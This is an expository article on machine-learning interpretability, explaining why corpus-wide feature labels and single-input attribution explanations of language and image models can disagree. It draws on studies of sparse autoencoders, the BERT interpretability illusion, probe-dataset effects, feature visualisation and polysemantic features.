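# When corpus-wide feature summaries and single-input explanations of a model disagree

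## What corpus-wide summaries and single-input explanations each measure

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a score, called a logit, to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It computes these scores through many layers of arithmetic, and interpretability research tries to work out what the intermediate numbers stand for and how the network uses them. Researchers do this in two main ways. To produce a corpus-wide summary, they run the model over a large body of text or images and describe one internal part of the network by its behaviour across all of it. To produce a single-input explanation, they pick one output and trace which parts of the input, or of the network, produced it.

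People who study image classifiers call corpus-wide summaries global explanations and single-input explanations local explanations. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe the difference as one between "what" and "where". A heat map over a photograph of a bird might show that the pixels around the eye were important, but not whether the network picked up the eye's colour, its shape or both. A catalogue of what each part of the network can recognise doesn't show which parts mattered for this bird. Researchers often apply both methods to the same part of a model, and the two descriptions do not always match.

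### Activations, features and dictionaries

For each token, each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers. Each number is an activation: it measures how strongly one unit responds to the input at that point. The obvious unit to interpret is the neuron, which Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define as one intermediate dimension of a layer's feed-forward block. (That block, usually called the MLP, processes each token's numbers separately, after the attention part of the layer has moved information between tokens.)

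Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A 1,000-dimensional space has at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can fit far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can assign each concept one of these directions, although the concepts then interfere with one another somewhat. Each neuron's activation then partly reflects many concepts.

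A feature is such a direction, or sometimes a single neuron, whose activation researchers try to interpret. To find the directions they commonly train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's activations. It encodes and decodes like this:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the model's list of activations at one layer and one token. The encoder turns it into a much longer list $f(x)$ with one entry per feature, and the ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation. Training rewards an $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ and penalises large total activation, so that only a few features are active at a time.

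In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized production model at the time. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so the features missed up to 35% of it. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens.

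Each feature thus has two vectors. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, say that the encoder vector reads from the model's state and the decoder vector writes into it. The two vectors need not concern the same thing. This causes much of the disagreement between corpus-wide summaries and single-input explanations, because researchers mostly label a feature by what activates it rather than by what it writes.

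A transcoder uses the same pair of equations as an SAE, but where an SAE learns to reconstruct its input, a transcoder learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore imitates a step of computation rather than describing a state. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* because an SAE feature downstream of an MLP may depend on too many neurons to trace, each with its own nonlinearity. Replacing the MLP with a transcoder makes it possible to follow links from feature to feature.

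### How researchers summarise a feature over a corpus

Automated corpus-wide summaries go back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2. Later pipelines mostly keep the same steps. Researchers run a corpus through the model, record each feature's activation on every token, and choose example passages, usually those with the strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues illustrated their features with passages from the top 20 inputs; other groups mix in some passages with weaker activations. A language model, the "explainer", then reads the passages and writes a short label. The label depends heavily on the choice of passages and on the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that different datasets gave inconsistent descriptions of the same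 neurons in the language model BERT.

OpenAI's method then scores each label by having a second model use it to predict the activation on each token of a text. The score measures how closely the predictions match the real activations. Only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored 0.8 or more. The LessWrong post *Automating interpretability with agents* describes two tests that need less compute because the scoring model makes only yes-or-no predictions. In detection, it predicts whether a whole sentence activates the feature, and in fuzzing, it predicts whether the highlighted tokens do.

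Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activating passages for each of a few hand-picked features, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Passages with strong activations matched the label well, and those with weaker activations matched less well. This tests specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature fires. The team found it much harder to measure sensitivity, which is whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present. A label with an excellent score can therefore still be too broad, because the feature may respond only to a narrower concept that the label covers.

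Feature labels have become much cheaper to produce. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that its open pipeline could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 in fees with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. The reliability of labels has not improved as much. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, point out that no feature comes with a correct answer to check against, that different explainer models often write contradictory labels for the same feature, and that a low score may reflect either a bad label or a badly formed feature, with no way to tell which from the score. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, skip the corpus and train a model to write the label directly from the feature's decoder direction.

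A corpus-wide summary can also describe effects. The simplest method multiplies the decoder direction by the matrix that converts the model's final state into logits, and lists the tokens that gain most. A more direct one is steering, in which researchers add the direction to the model's state while it runs:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + c\,\hat{w}$$

where $h$ is the state at one layer, $\hat{w}$ the feature's decoder direction scaled to length one, and $c$ the strength. They can average the resulting change in logits over a batch of prompts, or just read what the model writes. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the standard protocol is a label from the strongest contexts plus steering at one typical strength. That is a thin basis for a statement about what a feature does in general.

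### How researchers explain a single output

The oldest kind of single-input explanation is input attribution, which gives each pixel or token a score for its contribution to the output. The heat map of the bird is one. Attribution can also target features inside the model. Templeton and colleagues compute, for feature $i$,

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(x)\;\bigl(d_i \cdot \nabla_x(\ell_{\text{target}} - \ell_{\text{baseline}})\bigr)$$

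where $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation, $d_i$ its decoder direction, and the gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how fast the gap between two tokens' logits would change if the model's state moved. The product estimates how much of that gap would vanish if someone turned the feature off. It is a straight-line estimate of a curved function. Ablation does the real thing: set the activation to zero, run the rest of the model again, and see what changes. That takes a separate run for every active feature at every token, so researchers often use attribution to draw up a shortlist first. In the team's case studies, attribution and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8.

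One of those case studies used the prompt 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', which the model continues with "sad". By both attribution and ablation, the two features that contributed most to the model favoring "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Ranking features by average activation gave a different list, even without several features that fire on the start-of-text token. The "wanting to be alone" feature still ranked first, but it was followed by one for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and one for the word "alone". Those two fired strongly but explain little about the answer.

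Attribution graphs extend the idea to whole chains of features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each contribute to all later MLP outputs. For the prompt under study they add back the reconstruction errors, so that the substitute gives exactly the original output, and they hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The strength of the link from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is then simply

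$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

with $a_s$ the activation of $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ the weight connecting them. (Part of that weight is the same on every prompt, which is why some researchers also study global weights between features.) For any target feature, the incoming links add up to the total that decides whether it fires.

The full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Pruning cuts the number of features and other nodes about tenfold but reduces the behaviour the graph explains by around 20%. Researchers then label what remains and group features that play the same role. They test the resulting explanation by suppressing a group in the real model and checking whether the predicted features and outputs change. One of the method's known faults is that it doesn't explain why the model attended where it did.

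Ameisen and colleagues label the features in a graph by looking at the contexts in which each one is active, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. Much of the labelling in a single-input explanation therefore depends on the corpus, and a poor label can mislead readers even when the graph's arithmetic is correct.

### What fires a feature, what it usually does, and what it did here

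A short label such as "war" could describe what makes a feature fire, what the feature usually does to the output, or what it did on a particular input. These can differ, and people who write labels seldom say which one they mean.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that a description of what makes a neuron fire can leave its effect unclear. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might be preparing for a capital letter or counting sentences. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that fires mainly on text about business and competition but pushes the model towards the concept of war when they amplify it. The two topics are related, as in "trade war" and "bidding war", but the effect would be hard to guess from the inputs. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language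 Models* (2024) reports a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation and has no simple description in terms of its inputs.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 features per layer from two sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model. They gave each feature an input score, for how well the tokens that activate it match the tokens its decoder direction promotes, and an output score, for how much amplifying the feature promotes those tokens in the model's output. Features rarely scored high on both. A layer-8 feature that activates on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of about 0.000005, and amplifying it enough made the model just repeat "school". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount produced fluent sentences about hair. Input scores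 tended to be high in early layers and output scores in late ones.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well labels describe a feature's effect on a model's output. They gave a judge model a label and three sets of text, only one of which came from steering with the labelled feature, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one group of Gemma-2 SAE features, the judge picked the right set 49.2% of the time with labels from activating examples and 56.5% with labels from the tokens the decoder most promotes. On a test of what makes a feature fire, using neurons in a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, labels from activating examples did better, passing 85.6% of the time against 71.2% for the token-based labels.

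Even "what a feature usually does" is imprecise. Arad and colleagues compute their output score from a single neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the feature turned up very high. This is a sensible way to find features that steer well, which was their aim, but it is weaker evidence of a feature's typical effect at the strengths it reaches on ordinary text.

Inferring a general rule from one input is no safer. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine a researcher who finds, on one text, that a feature for Polish surnames causes a later feature to fire. The researcher cannot tell from that text alone whether English surnames would also make the later feature fire, or whether it would stay silent on other texts that contain Polish surnames.

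### Four kinds of disagreement

A summary and an explanation of the same feature can come apart in four ways. The examples are invented.

- Over meaning: the label is "legal contracts", but on a pancake recipe the feature's contribution is to mark the start of a numbered list.
- Over importance: ablating a "French text" feature upsets predictions all over the corpus, yet on one French riddle the model's answer stays the same without it.
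- Over direction of effect: a "politeness" feature raises the logit of "yes" on average and lowers it on one particular request.
- Over presence: the label is "drug dosages", the user asks how much aspirin to take, and the feature's activation is zero.

Many of these conflicts are only apparent. A decent check is to write out both accounts in full, including the quantity measured and the inputs covered, and see whether both could be true. For the politeness feature, an average gain of 0.4 logits over 10,000 prompts is compatible with a loss of 2 on one of them, and the two conflict only if someone reads the average as a rule for every prompt. Both labels for Gur-Arieh's war feature can also be true, since the business label concerns inputs and the war label concerns outputs. In the example about John, the lists by activation and by attribution rank different quantities, so they can differ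 without contradicting each other.

Apparent conflicts over a feature's meaning can be subtler. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and found three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. "Digital" is a fair label for all three, but on this prompt only the word's first letter mattered. A researcher would be right to group the features under "starts with D" when explaining the acronym, and would have no reason to change their general label.

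When a corpus-wide summary and a single-input explanation disagree about whether something is present, the first step is to establish whether it is missing from the graph, the dictionary or the model. Pruning removes active features from a graph when their influence is small. An SAE and a transcoder have separate dictionaries, so a feature in one need not have a counterpart in the other. A concept can also be missing from a dictionary but present in the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in a dictionary of 34 million features.

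In the aspirin case, by contrast, if "drug dosages" means that the feature fires on questions about doses, then it should have fired, but it did not. Kim and colleagues describe a known mechanism, feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions where another feature fires instead. This dispute is easy to settle, since anyone with the model and the SAE can compute the feature's activation on the aspirin question. If it is zero, the label is too broad. Disputes over what a feature contributed cannot be settled as directly, because ablation, gradient attribution and the links of a graph each define "contribution" a little differently.

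## How the choice of examples shapes a feature's description

A label is usually based on ten or twenty examples. If they all come from one corpus, or all from the feature's strongest activations, the label can fit them all and still be wrong about the feature. This mistake is hard to catch because the examples look normal.

### One neuron, three descriptions

The best-known demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). The team ran sentences from four corpora through BERT, an older Google language model: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 items from Wikipedia at large, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. For each sentence, they recorded BERT's last-layer activations at a special token that researchers often use as a summary of the whole text. These activations form a list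 of 768 numbers, and the team treated each position in the list as a neuron. They then found the sentences in each corpus that activated each neuron most.

The top sentences for neuron 221 differed across three datasets, although the model was the same. On the Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "song titles" would have seemed a safe label. On the question-answering passages, they opened with a date and reported an event, such as talks in June 2006 about a new stadium for Everton. In the novels, they described people taking things out, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

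To see how common this was, pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern that at least three of the sentences shared. They knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether it held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the activation space, or ten random sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
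|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Across the four corpora, each neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, although there is no reason to think that BERT uses them. The samples are small, but the gap between roughly 80% and 14% is far too wide to be due to chance. A coherent list of top examples is therefore poor evidence that the network uses a direction for anything.

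### Why unrelated directions produce patterns

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to the corpora, the geometry of BERT's activation space and the annotators.

Each corpus covers a narrow slice of English. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its activations with high accuracy, so the four corpora occupy largely separate regions of the activation space. The Quora question and the novel sentence that lie farthest in a given direction are therefore likely to have little in common. Pooling the corpora would not have solved this. When the team compared two corpora's top ten sentences for the same neuron, the ranges of activation overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, one corpus's top ten lay entirely above the other's, so a pooled list would have shown only one of the two patterns.

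That explains why the patterns differ. They appear at all because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest out in a given direction often come from the same neighbourhood. These sentences share a topic because they are neighbours, whatever the direction encodes. To test this, the team measured how closely a neuron's top sentences resembled one another and compared that with how closely each resembled its nearest neighbours in the full space. The two matched better for directions in which annotators had found a pattern than for those in which they had not (a score of 0.026 against 0.010). The difference is clear when all the data are combined, but it falls short of the usual significance threshold in each of the two Wikipedia corpora alone.

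A few outlying sentences also appear repeatedly among the top examples. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons, and the most distant 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. Removing these outliers did not eliminate the illusion.

Annotators also differed a good deal in how readily they saw patterns. One averaged 0.56 per direction and another 1.6.

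None of this means that BERT's directions are meaningless. The team distinguished three ways for a model to hold a concept, with mathematics as an example:

- A *global* concept has a direction that works everywhere. Start from any sentence, move that way, and sentences about mathematics become more common.
- A *dataset-level* concept has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus lies.
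- A *local* concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics sit together in a cluster, but no line of travel steadily leads to more of them.

They looked for the first two by counting words. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus into five bands by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs passed this test, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four corpora. That is still far above chance, so some global directions exist, but they mostly concern very common items such as "can", "is" and quotation marks. The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly are a bad way to find these directions, because a long sentence contains many concepts besides the one that raised its activation. If a direction mixes ten concepts, its ten strongest sentences might each illustrate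 a different one and seem unrelated.

The paper recommends testing every interpretation on several datasets. Its evidence comes mainly from the last layer of one model, and it covers whole sentences rather than single tokens. Two earlier layers were examined only informally.

### Corpus choice and sparse autoencoder features

The random-direction problem also affects SAEs, even though training pushes each SAE feature to stay inactive on most text. That sparsity should make a feature's top examples more likely to belong together than those of a BERT neuron. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built SAEs with feature directions or activation patterns restricted to random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. So a high label score does not establish that the SAE learned anything real.

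The closest successor to the BERT experiment is the work of van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They labelled and scored the same SAE features on two general collections of web text (the Pile and C4), on Wikipedia and on computer code, using one small and one mid-sized language model. In a separate experiment they kept the corpus fixed and changed only the random draw of ten examples from a feature's top hundred. They then computed how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features:

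$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score across conditions. A value near 1 means that each feature keeps its score when the conditions change, and a value under 0.5 counts as poor. Across four scoring methods, values ranged from 0.02 to 0.41 when the corpus changed and from −0.08 to 0.35 when only the draw changed. Rewording the label mattered much less, at least for the two methods that ask a model to predict activations token by token or to pick out the activating passages. Their values were all above 0.8.

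This did not show in the mean score for picking out activating passages, which stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on the smaller model whichever corpus the team used, even as individual features moved up and down the ranking. The ten best-scoring features on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than chance would predict. The shortfall was small, since chance predicts only half a shared feature with about 190 to choose from, but the two lists were unrelated.

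Some of this variation may be real. A feature for legal citations should score badly on computer code. But the Pile and C4 are both general web text, and van der Ben and colleagues argue that specialisation cannot explain the instability between them. Their corpora were also small, at 10,000 snippets of 32 tokens each, and larger ones might give steadier results. And the labels themselves stayed similar by an automatic measure of meaning even when the scores moved, so this is weaker evidence of changing descriptions than neuron 221 was. (The measure may be too blunt to notice a small but important change of wording.)

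How much would more examples help? Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a label as an estimate from a sample and work out its margin of error. Suppose researchers judge a label by AUROC, the probability that an input with the concept activates the neuron more than an input without it. With probability $1-\delta$, the measured value lies within

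$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\,\rho\,(1-\rho)\,n}}$$

of the true one, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $\rho$ the fraction of them that contain the concept. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.045 for a concept in a tenth of the images. For a concept in one image out of a thousand it is about 0.43, which is useless on a scale where 0.5 means guessing. Yan and colleagues therefore suggest resampling the dataset many times and reporting a set of candidate labels instead of a single winner.

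The formula assumes that the sample comes from the same source as the inputs the researcher cares about. More data reduces sampling error, but it does not correct for a corpus that differs from those inputs. Another million Quora questions would have made the description "song titles" look even more certain for neuron 221.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, found a neat way to change the text while keeping the meaning. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one to the other without loss. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Google's Gemma-3-27B. The test covered features that fired on a sentence in English and on a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels on Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, named a topic. At a late layer, these features failed to fire on the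 same content in:

- 7.3% of cases for an English paraphrase,
- 15.4% for the Russian original,
- 25.6% for Serbian in Latin letters,
- 34.6% for Serbian in Cyrillic letters.

One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on every version of a sentence about a Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic. In a manual check of some of the missed features, the labels were largely accurate for each feature's own top examples, so reading only those examples would not have revealed a problem.

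Because Karne chose features that already worked in English and Russian, the gap between those languages and Serbian is probably exaggerated. This objection doesn't apply to the gap between the two Serbian scripts. A related feature may also have fired in place of the missing one. If so, the model had not lost the content, and only the label was too broad. An obvious remedy would be to draw examples from more languages, which need not cost much. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes labelling 540 features from text in 15 languages for about $50.

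Corpus choice matters even earlier, when researchers train the SAE. According to *FaithfulSAE* (2025), an SAE trained on text unlike the model's own training data often captures quirks of that text instead of patterns inside the model. The paper proposes training the SAE on text the model generates. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that choosing more diverse training text often raised label scores, but SAEs trained on randomly selected text reconstructed the model's activations more accurately.

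Some findings change little when the examples change. *NeST* (2026) searched for neurons that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, then repeated the search with a different collection of harmful prompts. The two sets of neurons overlapped by 90.2% on average. This was a mild test, because both collections consisted of harmful prompts and the harmless ones stayed the same. The search was also for neurons that respond to a known distinction, and agreement on that is easier to reach than agreement on an open-ended description.

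### Probe datasets for image classifiers

Researchers often label an image model's neurons from a fixed list of concepts. They run the model on a "probe" dataset in which people have marked objects and their parts, and match each neuron to the concept that fits best. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues did this for one scene classifier with each of two widely used probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

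Neurons with several real meanings could account for some of this. But when the team tested a neuron's label from one dataset on the other, it usually scored below the method's own cut-off. If both labels were right, we would expect higher scores.

Explanations of whole classes also changed with the dataset. The concepts that best accounted for the prediction "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal. The team also tried a method that finds, for each concept, the direction separating images that contain it from images that don't. For 32 concepts, the directions from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Each direction recognised its concept fairly well within its own dataset, so the low similarity was not simply due to bad directions.

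Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the datasets contain different things. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. This is sensible for describing ordinary behaviour, but it won't reveal a trigger that neither dataset contains.

### Reading only the top of the range

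Feature visualisation avoids the limits of a corpus by generating an image instead of selecting one. Researchers start from random noise and adjust the pixels to make a unit's activation as high as they can. The resulting picture is supposed to show what the unit responds to.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes such synthetic pictures as it processes photographs. They studied units in the final layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, because each stands for a known class. If a synthetic picture for the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. For every layer, the team correlated the activations from synthetic pictures with those from photographs. They scaled the scores so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs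 of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Where it was roughly 0, the activations from photographs of cats were about as similar to those from synthetic cats as to those from photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes.

Geirhos and colleagues allow for synthetic pictures to differ in low-level detail, but the mismatch extends into middle layers that earlier work had associated with parts of objects. This weakens the argument that the pictures may differ in texture and still have the right parts.

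They also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show anything. They added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic picture and switches a unit's behaviour accordingly. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a doughnut. Doing this to the whole final layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

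Their mathematical argument applies more widely. A visualisation approximates the input where a function reaches its maximum. For almost any class of functions, including neural networks, there is another function with the same maximum and minimum, at the same inputs, that behaves quite differently elsewhere. Someone who knows only the extremes therefore can't guarantee even whether a new image will bring the unit closer to its maximum or its minimum. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be more predictable. The team recommends using visualisations to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them. *VITAL* (2025) responds to this criticism by generating pictures whose internal activations are distributed like those of real images, rather than simply maximising one unit.

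Using real examples avoids artificial inputs but can have the same bias towards extreme activations. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents a method for labelling neurons in image models, reports that its labels matched well for images in the top 0.1% of a neuron's activations. Images from the top 1% and 5% began to show quite different concepts, only loosely related to the label. Labels for simple properties such as colours fit these lower-activation images better than labels for complex properties did.

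Labelling pipelines choose examples in different ways. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that nobody has documented Neuronpedia's procedure in detail, and compares it with a method that samples 15 examples evenly from a feature's top 1,000. Kim and colleagues' DECODE system also samples weaker activations by splitting a feature's activating examples into four bands by strength and taking five from each. According to earlier findings summarised by van der Ben and colleagues, labels from top examples are short and specific but leave out much of what the feature does, while labels from the whole range can become too broad.

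### When the brightest patch is not the cause

Even with well-chosen images, a researcher has to decide where in each image to look. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a separate list of activations for each one. Researchers usually find the patches where a feature is most active and name the feature after what those patches show. But attention mixes information across the whole image, so by the later layers a patch's activations may depend mostly on other parts of the image.

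In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) handle this by running a single-input explanation on the examples behind the summary. Their method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), takes the feature's activation as the output to explain and traces it back to the image patches that produced it. They applied it to SAE features in CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions.

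For one feature, the activation map suggests an open mouth, but tracing shows that the feature also needs eyes and a nose, so the team calls it "roaring face". Another feature, "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background. Its activation came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and it fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. A label based on the most active patch would have been wrong for both features. In these cases, the corpus-wide summary disagrees with the single-input explanation, and the summary needs correcting.

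Han and colleagues checked the tracing with a patch-insertion test. They started with a blank image, added patches of the original one at a time in order of supposed importance, and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. At every layer they tested, adding patches in the order given by the tracing restored the activation much faster than adding the brightest patches first. The tracing did slightly better even for features whose brightest patch was in a sensible place. The test also has a weakness, because a few patches on a blank background are no more natural an input than a synthetic image.

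The team inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand and flagged those whose brightest patches did not match the traced evidence. It flagged very few before layer 9. The flagged share peaked at about 14% at layer 22, where it included abstract features such as "knight in armour" and "three". The brightest patch was a fair guide for most features, but a researcher who looks only at activation maps cannot tell which features are the exceptions.

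Later work changes how researchers pick the examples as well as how they read them. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, sample one location from each image, giving a higher probability to locations that contributed more to the model's output, so that sky and grass do not fill the sample. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes a more direct check, which strengthens a feature in an existing image's activations and uses a second network to turn the result back into a picture, so that a researcher can see what the feature adds. The second network's own biases will also affect the picture.

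## Features that respond to several unrelated things

Better examples won't fully solve the problem if a feature responds to two unrelated things. Suppose a feature reaches an activation of 10 on one word and 6 on an unrelated name. If the word occurs at least twenty times in the corpus, the top twenty examples will all contain it, and the label will mention only the word. When someone traces a prompt that contains the name and finds that the feature helped cause the answer, the feature's label will have nothing to do with the question.

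The summary and the single-input explanation are both based on correct measurements, but the summary leaves out the feature's weaker meaning, which this prompt uses. The overlap also causes a problem on other texts, because a feature adds the same decoder direction whatever made it fire. The word therefore also pushes the model slightly towards answers that suit the name, and other features have to outweigh that push.

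### "Synergy" and Michael Jordan

Ameisen and colleagues found such a feature when they traced how a small 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model answers "basketball" with 65% confidence. One path in the graph runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general. The other runs from "Michael Jordan" through features for discussions of basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

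The team grouped the features at the start of this second path into one "supernode". Some respond to "Michael", one early feature responds to the full name, some respond to other celebrities, and some respond to both Michael Jordan and unrelated things. One of the last kind fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan", but the team kept it in the group because its response to the name was what mattered on this prompt.

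Suppressing the whole group had a large effect on the logit for "basketball" and a smaller one on the sport features, which supports the account of two parallel paths. The evidence about the "synergy" feature is less direct, because the experiment also suppressed the rest of the group.

One fix is to give each feature several labels. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that does this and scores how much the labels differ. For one neuron in a large version of GPT-2, the labels cover quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles. This helps only if the sampled examples include every meaning. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of test passages will probably contain neither, so it can't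 show whether any label for the feature is right.

SAEs were meant to get rid of polysemantic units, but training does not always favour that. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, reducing polysemanticity either worsens reconstruction or makes the use of features less efficient. In this theory, even the best possible SAE mixes concepts, to a degree that depends on how often they occur together. This could explain a feature that responds to two topics that share many texts, but it less obviously explains one that responds to both "synergy" and a basketball player.

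The problem may also be worst in the features that researchers meet most often. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and measured each feature's "dominance", its share of all the activation on an input:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

The dictionaries held between 4,000 and 128,000 features, yet the ten that fired most often made up a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and more than 30% in some SAEs. The most dominant features were systematically harder to interpret, and more of them were near-duplicates of other features. An average label score that counts every feature equally can hide these problems. But dominance measures activation, not effect on the output, and the two can differ greatly, as they did for the prompt about John wanting to be alone.

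### Adding 6 and 9 in a journal citation

A feature with a far stranger set of examples turned out to have a single function. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes this feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, as it processes the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The model estimates the sum on one path and works out the last digit on another. On the last-digit path, the feature fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it activates features for sums that end in 5.

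The team then looked at where the feature fires in ordinary text, and found examples with no topic in common:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, each period lasts 38 or 39 minutes. One starts at minute 6, so the model has to predict that it ends at minute 45.
- In a business table, costs rise by about $9,000 a month, and the next entry after $26,880 is $35,820.
- In a passage about polymer materials, a citation gives the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, and the next thing to predict is the year, 1995.

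*Polymer* began in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number. For the cited volume, 36, that gives 1959 + 36 = 1995. This adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, though the citation shows neither a sum nor the number 1959.

The attribution graph for this citation shows much the same calculation. The team recognised five of its features from its graphs of plain addition. These five combine with two groups of features about the journal, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in years that end in 0. The second group presumably supplies the 9, since the year before a founding year ending in 0 ends in 9. The 6+9 feature then activates the features for a sum ending in 5, which promote a year ending in 5.

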